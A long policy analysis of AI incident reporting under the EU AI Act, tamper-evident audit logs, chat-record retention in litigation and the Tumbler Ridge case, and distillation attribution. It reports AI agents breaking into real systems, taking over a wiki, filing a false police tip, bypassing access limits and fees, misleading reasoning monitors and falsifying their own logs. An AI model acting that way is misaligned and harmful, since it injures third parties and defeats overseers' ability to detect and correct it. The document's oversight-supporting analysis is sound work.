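The argument for "real-world conditions" looks stronger in the wiki case. OpenAI had meant to keep the Hugging Face agents off the internet, whereas it deliberately let the wiki agents read live websites. But serious harm is much harder to find in the wiki case. The agents stole nothing, and the main known consequence is the hours the site's operator spent cleaning up.

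According to act legal, the Code's commitments apply throughout a model's life, including before release, so OpenAI may have promised more than the Act requires. That promise is weaker than it sounds, because the fines are for breaking the Act, and a company accused of breaking the Code could argue that the Act never applied.

### The AI Office's powers

Developers of models released since August 2025 have had duties under Article 55 from the start, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

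Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover, for refusing to provide information or access as for other breaches. A company that withholds a file can therefore be fined as much as for the violation the file would prove. The article also covers negligence, so the AI Office does not have to show that the company meant to mislead it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for such refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which does not match Article 101.

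For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Even a 1% chance of paying that is an expected cost of €6 million, several times California's largest fine for a violation. But the Commission must set fines in proportion to the breach, and it would be unlikely to impose the maximum for one late report.

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An incident might therefore be reportable if it involved a model released in September 2025 but not if it involved one released in July 2025, and outsiders may not know which model was running. The Act is not yet fully enforced for older models, although Regnier told reporters on 11 September that it was "fully enforced" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

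The wiki takeover raises another problem of timing, because the agents had finished before the AI Office had any power to penalize a failure to report. If the Commission wanted to fine OpenAI for delay, the safest approach would be to base the fine on the days after 2 August.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. By then the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's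 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. The wiki was not one of the two incidents that Constantin says these cases concern.

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. An incident that takes six months to resolve produces about eight reports under the Code, so 100 such incidents a year would produce 800. Reading them at a day each would occupy only about four of the 36. The same unit also has to test frontier models and reconstruct what thousands of agents did, which takes far longer. The AI Office had already struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

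### Did Europe do better than California?

The best evidence for the European rule is that the EU received a report of the Hugging Face breach and California did not. Much of the difference comes from the Code, which lists serious cyberattacks separately and doesn't require an injury. If OpenAI did report the wiki takeover, the EU also learned of an event that caused no serious harm. US politicians received less information. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer.

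A report also gives the AI Office a written account to check against the company's files, as the US road-safety regulator had in the Cruise case.

The first argument against relying on this duty is that outside researchers uncovered the wiki takeover. They also reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If so, it may not have had to file a report, but the AI Office could judge this only from the company's statement and the researchers' account. When the Hugging Face breach became public, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate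 blog".

The reports are also confidential, so null compliance is as much of a problem under EU law as under California's. Outsiders could settle the dispute over whether a wiki report exists if they could see a list of filings. EU law also does not require an independent investigation after a serious incident, as GovAI has pointed out. The AI Office may investigate, but a company that reports promptly can still be the only one that ever examines its logs. When OpenAI adopted a voluntary disclosure framework on 16 September, it published six reports on cases it had chosen itself. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

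On balance the European rule did better at getting information to an authority, but there is little sign that it helped anyone discover an incident. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers. It might have learned of the wiki story that way before Reuters did, since people inside OpenAI were willing to talk. The Commission could also publish the company's name and the date of each report while keeping the contents secret. Some companies would then hesitate to file, because journalists and customers are likely to ask questions about even a bare entry on a list. Publishing the entries six months late would make companies less reluctant, and researchers could still check whether a company had reported an incident they had found.

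## Audit logs that can serve as evidence

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic, which develops the model, noticed on 28 September. Both Anthropic and the police department had a record of the incident, but for 72 days nobody at either knew about it, so Anthropic could not report it.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

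The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. The company had found its Claude models misbehaving in four ways. They used a software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed on 30 July and 9 September.

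A test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder and had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the website gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

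ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that police learned of the tip on 7 October and called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Police then searched the website's records and found the message, which had been marked as spam and never reached a detective, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's report dates the notification to 8 October and says the company told the police as soon as it finished its technical review.

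Nearly all of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew. Under a rule like New York's, which gives developers 72 hours to report, the police would have heard on 1 October, after 75 days, instead of on 7 October, after 81.

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Bot Mutiny adds that the company built new blocking tools, which stopped all the described cases in Anthropic's tests, and is moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems. Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) notes that the cut in web access covers only evaluations, while some cases came from internal use. In one of these, Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the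 fee while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. The company is relying on the new tools for such work.

### Having a log and reading it

In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts (full records of a model's work on a task) from hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The agents found three break-ins at real organisations. But the search missed a set of transcripts, as Anthropic explained in its assessment of 9 September. The company identified the missing set in August, while assembling files for the evaluator METR, and found in it a fourth break-in, from January.

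The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. At ten minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 40,000 working years to review the full set, and more than 750 to review only the flagged transcripts.

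Anthropic found the false tip 19 days after it published that assessment. The big search may not have included the transcript, or it may have included it without flagging it, since a search for break-ins is unlikely to flag the use of a web form.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead an AI monitor that reads it. In the worst of the four break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious code on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that they were real. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have caught the other three break-ins but missed this one, because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was being done.

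The company had made a similar mistake itself. In July it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. An investigator should treat a model's reasoning as a statement that may be wrong, and rely more on the list of commands it ran and the replies it received.

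Monitoring during a test shortens the delay most. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a human. In the company's tests, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour behind the break-ins. Each alert is also useful evidence of when the company had reason to know about a problem. That date is missing from the European dispute over the German wiki.

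If the reporting deadline starts when somebody notices an event, companies have a reason to log a lot but read little, because they don't have to report what they never notice. A law could start the deadline when the event enters the log, but a developer with hundreds of millions of transcripts would then break the law constantly without knowing it. It seems fairer to require companies to scan high-risk logs within, say, 30 days, and to treat them as knowing whatever a competent scan would have found. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had until 17 August to find the false tip. Lawyers would argue about what counts as competent, but a regulator could test a company's scanner by planting known incidents in a sample of transcripts.

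### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. A general-purpose model filling in random web forms during a test would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The log must help people identify when the system may become dangerous or has been substantially modified. It must also help the provider and the deployer (the company or authority that uses the system) monitor the system after sale. The article does not list which events to record. Two providers could both claim to comply even if one records every score its hiring program gives, with the software version that produced it, and the other records little more than errors and restarts.

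Remote biometric identification is the exception. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a railway station with a watchlist. Their logs must contain at least:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the database against which the system checked the data
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

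If guards detain the wrong passenger, an investigator can use these four items to find the image, the watchlist and the people who approved the match. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The four items do not include images that produced no match. This spares thousands of passers-by from having their faces stored, but nobody can later use the required log to prove that the system missed someone it should have recognised.

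Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Each is responsible only for logs under its own control, so if a hiring program runs on the vendor's servers, the employer may have no logs to keep. The technical documentation must be available for ten years, so evidence of how a system was designed can last twenty times as long as evidence of what it did to a particular person.

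The logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The EU has moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

Suppose an employer starts using a newly released hiring program in December 2027.

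| Date | Event | Is the log still there? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | The program rejects an applicant and logs the decision | Yes |
| 10 July 2028 | The six-month minimum ends | The employer and vendor may delete it |
| 5 September 2028 | In the eighth month, the applicant learns from a former recruiter that the program marked down people with career breaks | Probably not |
| 2 October 2028 | A regulator asks for the log | Probably not |

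The applicant's delay was reasonable, because rejected candidates usually aren't told how the decision was made. The regulator could argue that six months was too short for a hiring program, since the Act requires an "appropriate" period. But a company that had kept its logs for exactly the six-month minimum would have a good defence.

Anthropic's January break-in is a real example of the same problem. The company found it in August, more than six months later. If the company had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would probably never have learned of the fourth break-in.

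Keeping every log for years would put far more personal data at risk, so a longer minimum for everything is hard to justify. A legislature could instead require companies to delete the bulky and sensitive parts after six months and keep a short entry for, say, three years. The entry would contain the time, the software version, the result and a hash of the deleted data. The rejected applicant could then at least show which version was used on her application, and the regulator could test that version on similar applications if the vendor still had it.

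The Act also sets a lower maximum fine for failing to keep logs than for the worst breach those logs could prove. Under Article 99, a company that fails to keep required logs can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for using AI for a banned purpose is 7% or €35 million. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, those limits are €30 million and €70 million. If the logs were the only proof of a banned use, the company would risk a smaller fine by destroying them.

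### How to make a log tamper-evident

Article 12 does not require protection against a company that edits its own log. An administrator can usually change a line in an ordinary log file without leaving a trace. Cryptographers have known for decades how to make such changes detectable, and the method takes four steps.

**The log should store a hash of each entry.** A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. If somebody changes "submitted form" to "opened form" in an entry, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different entry with the same hash. Hashing alone achieves little, because an administrator who changes an entry can also replace its hash.

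**Chaining the entries** makes each hash cover both the new entry and the previous hash. If h is the hash function, the hash stored with entry 500 is h(entry 500, hash 499), and the next is h(entry 501, hash 500). Changing entry 500 therefore changes hash 500 and every hash after it. An administrator could still recalculate the rest of the chain in seconds. But if someone outside the company had recorded hash 600 before the change, the recalculated version would not match it.

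A hash chain is slow to check. To confirm that entry 500 belongs to a chain whose latest hash is for entry 1,000,000, an outsider has to recompute every hash in between.

Building a **Merkle tree** makes checking the log much faster. The computer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process on the results until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, depends on every entry in the log.

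Suppose a log has eight entries, and a regulator already has the log's root hash. The company gives the regulator entry 3, along with three hashes to show that the entry is genuine. The regulator hashes the entry, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

| Step | What the regulator hashes together | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hash of entry 3, which it calculates, and the supplied hash of entry 4 | The hash for entries 3–4 |
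| 2 | The supplied hash for entries 1–2 and the result of step 1 | The hash for entries 1–4 |
| 3 | The result of step 2 and the supplied hash for entries 5–8 | The root |

If the result matches the root, entry 3 was in the log when the root was made, and nobody has changed it since. The regulator has not seen any of the other seven entries. (Someone could guess a very short entry and check the guess against its hash, so designers usually add a random number to each entry before hashing it.)

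The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, and each level halves the number of branches. Twenty levels are enough for 2^20 (1,048,576) entries, so proving that one entry belongs to a log of about a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds one hash. For the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, a proof would take 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

The log can serve as evidence only if someone else has the root before a dispute begins. From 1995, the US company Surety printed a hash covering its customers' records each week in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times*. To backdate a document, a forger would have had to change copies of the newspaper in libraries. Today a company could send its root to a regulator every hour. It could then alter a new entry without detection only until it sent the next root.

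When the log grows, the company can also use a similarly short list of hashes to prove that the new tree contains all of the old one in the same order. An outsider who keeps the old roots can therefore check that the company has only added to its log.

In *Hoffer v. Tellone*, the judge doubted that the missing taser video had ever existed. If the taser had entered a hash of each video in a tamper-evident log as it recorded, the log would have settled that question. It would not have restored the video or shown why it was missing, so the plaintiff would still have had to prove intent.

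### How Certificate Transparency exposed Symantec

The largest test of this idea comes from the web. When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and any authority that browsers trust can generally issue one for any website. In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, obtained a false certificate for Google's sites, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The public learned of this about seven weeks later, when an Iranian user posted about a browser warning.

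Google engineers responded by proposing Certificate Transparency. A certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs built as Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours, and browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without such promises. Anyone can search the logs for certificates that name their website. An authority can still issue a wrong certificate, but it is hard to use one without the website's real owner being able to see it.

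On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, logged a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. A pre-certificate is the version an authority submits just before it issues the final certificate. Google found the entry in the logs and described it publicly four days later. Symantec dismissed the employees responsible, saying they had created the pre-certificate during an internal test.

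Symantec then reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Google searched the public logs again and, by its own account, found several more within minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. As with Cruise's crash report, outsiders could compare a company's written account with a record the company could no longer change. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. It had previously required this only for a stricter type of certificate.

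In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, used the logs to find more certificates that should not have been issued. Google's engineers investigated and concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec called that greatly exaggerated and said only 127 had been wrongly issued. Google nevertheless announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates in stages, ending in October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a minority stake.

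The logs worked here partly because Google knew exactly which certificates it had ordered, so it could recognise a false one immediately. Google also made the browser, so it could punish Symantec without going to court. Few people who read an AI company's logs would have either advantage, and those logs could not be public anyway because they contain personal data and trade secrets. A developer could publish its roots and show the entries only to an authority, but the authority would then have to do the searching that thousands of website owners do for certificates.

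### False and missing entries

A tamper-evident log can prove that an entry has not changed since somebody published the root, but not that the entry was true when the computer wrote it. If a program records a break-in as a routine download, the log will preserve the false description. Agents have falsified some records of their own activity, so an investigator cannot rely on a log that an agent wrote about itself.

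The tree also cannot show that the log is complete, because an event that was never logged leaves no gap. Events can go unlogged without any bad intent. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, between May 2025 and April 2026 a setting at Anthropic meant for internal use turned off both logging and the filters against biological weapons for contractors rating its models. About 50,000 people had that access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Some record of these must exist, since the company could count them, but no filter marked the dangerous ones at the time. Hashing the logs every hour for those eleven months would have produced thousands of valid roots without revealing anything about the missing entries.

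Comparing two records of the same activity can reveal both problems. Suppose an agent's log lists 9,940 requests to outside websites, but the network equipment that carried its traffic recorded 10,000. The 60 missing requests need an explanation, and the equipment's log shows where they went. In Philadelphia, the police tip records matched what Anthropic reported. On the German wiki, the site's edit history preserved thousands of posts that OpenAI had not disclosed. Such comparisons work much less well when an agent stays inside the company's own systems, because every record there belongs to the same owner.

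### Who should hold the log

Ideally, the systems that carry out the agent's commands, rather than the agent itself, should write the official record of its actions. They can write it to a server that the agent cannot reach and that a different team runs. Neither an engineer nor the agent can then hide a mistake without someone else's help. But both teams work for the same company, so this offers little protection if senior managers want a record to disappear.

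An outside copy deals with that case, and it means the other side in a US court would not have to prove that the company destroyed the original on purpose.

Sending roots to an outsider takes very little data. One root an hour comes to 8,760 a year, or about 280 kilobytes at 32 bytes each, so a regulator could keep a year of roots from a hundred developers in 28 megabytes. The roots contain no readable personal data or trade secrets. The regulator could use them to show that a company had edited a log or falsely denied that it ever existed, but not to recover the contents of a deleted log.

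Full copies would solve this, but they are expensive and risky to store, so they make most sense for records such as those of hacking tests run with the usual safeguards switched off. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in such tests. An independent custodian could store the files in encrypted form, and the regulator would need a court order or the company's consent to open them. A company could still withhold the key, so the law would have to punish that as heavily as destroying the files.

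Outside access can also lead a company to examine its own records more closely. Anthropic found its January break-in only because it was collecting files for METR. Its agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the incident periods, lets employees share confidential information, and runs for eight weeks with an option to extend. OpenAI had given its investigators six days and set the period they could examine. Such reviews are expensive (the OpenAI investigation used $400,000 in computing), and both companies agreed to them voluntarily.

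### Standards for agent logs

Investigators can compare logs from two companies only if the logs describe events in similar ways. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed activity logs, real-time monitoring, and identifiers that would tell others which agent they were dealing with. An identifier would help less against an agent that removed it, unless websites turned away agents without one.

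Several groups are working on parts of this. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many software companies use, has been drafting common names for events such as model calls and tool use. That would make logs easier to search, but it wouldn't stop someone from editing them. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has designed a system called SCITT in which a company signs a statement, enters it in a log that it can only add to, and receives a receipt based on the same kind of proof as Certificate Transparency. The group had software supply chains in mind, but such a log could also record an agent's actions. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on how to identify and authorise agents, including how to log their actions verifiably and trace those actions to the person who gave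 permission.

ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging in AI systems. Its content could matter a great deal in Europe if the EU adopts it for Article 12 of the AI Act, because companies that follow an officially recognised European standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. If the standard described only which events to record, companies could meet the logging requirement with a log that any administrator could rewrite. Requiring companies to hash the entries and send the root hash to an outsider once a day would add little cost, and they would have until December 2027 to build the system.

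## Chat and usage records held by AI companies

When someone uses a chatbot to plan a crime or copy a protected work, the best evidence is often the provider's record of the conversation. Providers mostly keep these records for business reasons and delete them on schedules they choose. Two disputes, over newspaper copyright in New York and a mass shooting in Canada, tested what such records can prove and what a company must do with them.

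### What a provider stores

A provider normally holds a user's email address, payment details and the IP addresses the user connected from, along with the user's prompts and the model's answers. It may also keep safety flags, which software or staff attach to chats that may break the provider's rules.

Companies keep these records for different lengths of time. A chat can stay in a user's account indefinitely unless the user deletes it. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within about 30 days, and Willison (2025) noted that the company had the same policy for temporary chats and for answers sent through its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer policy let it keep flagged chats for up to two years and the scores from its safety filters for up to seven years.

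Some business customers can contract for zero retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the answers. OpenAI offers this to approved API customers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want zero retention, but it also suits a company that plans to misuse the model. The provider still has to count usage to bill the customer. An investigator could therefore learn, for example, that a customer made two million requests in March, but would have to ask the customer what the requests were about.

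### Deleted chats in the *New York Times* case

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission and that the models could reproduce them. The publishers wanted to see what ChatGPT had told its users, to show how often it reproduced their articles.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The publishers feared that the deleted chats included evidence they needed. OpenAI called the order an overreach that put its users' privacy at risk. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to lift the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe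 copyright.

If he was right, deletion biases the evidence as well as reducing it. Suppose 10,000 out of a million chats, or 1%, reproduce an article. If users delete half of those chats and a tenth of the others, 5,000 of the remaining 896,000 chats reproduce an article, or about 0.56%. An expert who studied only the remaining chats would underestimate the rate of copying by almost half, even though nobody at OpenAI had done anything wrong.

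The order applied only to future deletions and came in the 17th month of the lawsuit, so it could not preserve most of what users had deleted before then. The data that OpenAI still holds because of the case begins in April 2025, probably because OpenAI had not yet erased chats that users deleted in the 30 days before the order. The order did not affect zero-retention customers, since OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

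OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved on 9 October. The company must keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) adds that OpenAI must also keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts that the two sides agreed on.

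### Handing over 20 million chats

The next dispute was about who could read the chats. OpenAI had itself proposed a sample of 20 million chats with names and other identifying details removed (Lee, 2026). It later offered to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. It argued that handing over the whole sample would expose the private conversations of people with no connection to the case.

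In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. Judge Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) lists the three safeguards Judge Wang considered sufficient: the sample was tiny compared with the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, the chats were de-identified, and a protective order limited how the parties could use them.

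She also found that chats without any of the plaintiffs' content could be relevant to fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. If OpenAI argues that people rarely use ChatGPT as a substitute for a newspaper, the publishers need the other chats to calculate how rare it is. A search for newspaper names would also miss an article that ChatGPT had reproduced without naming its source.

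Once a court has opened a set of records, more people tend to ask for it. In a December brief, OpenAI (2025) objected to a further order to give the same 20 million chats to the plaintiffs in a related class action. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. If OpenAI had kept only recent logs, the publishers would have been studying a product that no longer behaved as it did when they sued.

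### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims included her mother, her half-brother and five students at the local secondary school.

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her chats eight months earlier, in June 2025, after she described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Israel National News, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that employees debated whether she posed a real threat and that some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities. The company's leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the company said it had not identified credible or imminent planning.

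After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) with information about her use of ChatGPT. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the earlier flag about ten days after the shooting. According to CKOM, an RCMP spokesman said the newspaper's headline that OpenAI staff had "raised alarms" was somewhat misleading, because they had raised them only inside the company.

OpenAI then disclosed that the shooter had got around the ban with a second account. It told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that it had discovered that account only after the police announced her name. OpenAI also set out "immediate steps" in the letter and said it would have told the police about her activity if these had been in place earlier, according to CP24 (2026). That is OpenAI's own judgement of a policy it wrote after learning what happened, so it is weak evidence of how the policy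 would work in a less obvious case.

The Canadian authorities mostly responded with plans. British Columbia said in July that it was considering suing OpenAI, and *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Strickland, 2026) described the company's failure to notify the police as the basis for a claim. In September a press report alleged that ChatGPT had vividly described to the shooter what a shotgun would do in a classroom. The province's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, and Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. *Parliament to address AI safety* (The Canadian Press, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether he meant a bill his party had already proposed. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed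 weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described further allegations that the chatbot had given the shooter advice about weapons and joined in violent fantasies.

### Keeping a record and acting on it

A stricter duty to keep records would not have prevented the shooting. OpenAI had the chats, its software had flagged them, and its staff had read them, but the company had no duty to tell anyone. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that Parliament had set no clear rules for what an AI company must do when it detects potentially dangerous behaviour. Canada's federal privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but doesn't require the company to do so.

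If OpenAI had erased the banned account's chats after 30 days, those from June 2025 would have been gone by the end of July, and British Columbia would have much less to base a lawsuit on. The flags a company keeps are evidence of what it knew, so a duty to act works best alongside a duty to keep records.

A duty to report threats is also harder to design than a duty to store them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider flags 10,000 users a year in one country for violent content, and that five of them will later attack someone. With a strict threshold, the provider refers 50 users to the police, including one of the five. With a looser one, it refers 2,000, including four. The looser rule would give the police a chance to stop three more attackers, but they would have to look into 1,950 more people, or 650 for each additional attacker. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what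 the police do about each referral. Checking whether someone owns a gun is a small burden, but 1,950 armed visits, nearly all to people who were writing crime fiction or having a bad week, would do real harm.

Wherever legislators set the threshold, they could require the company to record who reviewed a flagged account, what the reviewer recommended and why the company did or didn't call the police. A regulator could then review a sample of these decisions without waiting for a massacre. The records would also make it hard for a company to claim afterwards that nobody had considered the risk.

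### Tracing distillation through accounts

OpenAI did not notice the shooter's second account until the police published a name it could look for. Companies that suspect a rival of copying their models face the same difficulty with thousands of accounts. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The technique is legal in itself, and AI companies routinely use it on their own models. Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat its use by competitors as a breach of their terms of service.

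Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says linked the accounts to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers; the accounts also shared payment methods and timing |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
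| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

The total comes to about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily make in a few months. The accounts stood out only when Anthropic compared them and saw similar prompts arriving in huge numbers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider that deleted its account data quickly, or handled it under zero-retention terms, would have trouble finding such patterns.

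OpenAI made a similar accusation in a February 2026 memo to a US congressional committee. The company said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and it described networks of unauthorised resellers, according to Taipei Times (2026).

In September three US security agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), lists the models that each company allegedly used, but not the records the list is based on.

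Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. Perhaps the agencies merged several campaigns, or meant later versions of V3. The mistake doesn't show that the accusation is false, but it is a reason to seek the underlying records. The agencies may also have relied on the AI companies' data, in which case the advisory is not independent confirmation.

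Resellers weaken the evidence because the provider sees the reseller's accounts instead of the final customer's. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. If a developer bought a third of such a network's traffic, the provider could show that the network broke its terms, but only the reseller's customer list could show which third was the developer's, and the reseller has a strong incentive not to keep one. Identity checks like those proposed for cloud customers would help only if resellers had to carry them out too. The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records, which would expose a campaign spread across several of them but would also circulate more data about everyone else.

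Even perfect attribution would prove only that a company's staff had collected the outputs. An investigator would need the developer's files or an admission to show that the staff had trained a model on those outputs. Some researchers have published such admissions. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In 2025, Alibaba's researchers described generating training material with GPT-4. These papers are better evidence of training than any account log, though they don't show that the work involved fake accounts or broke any law.

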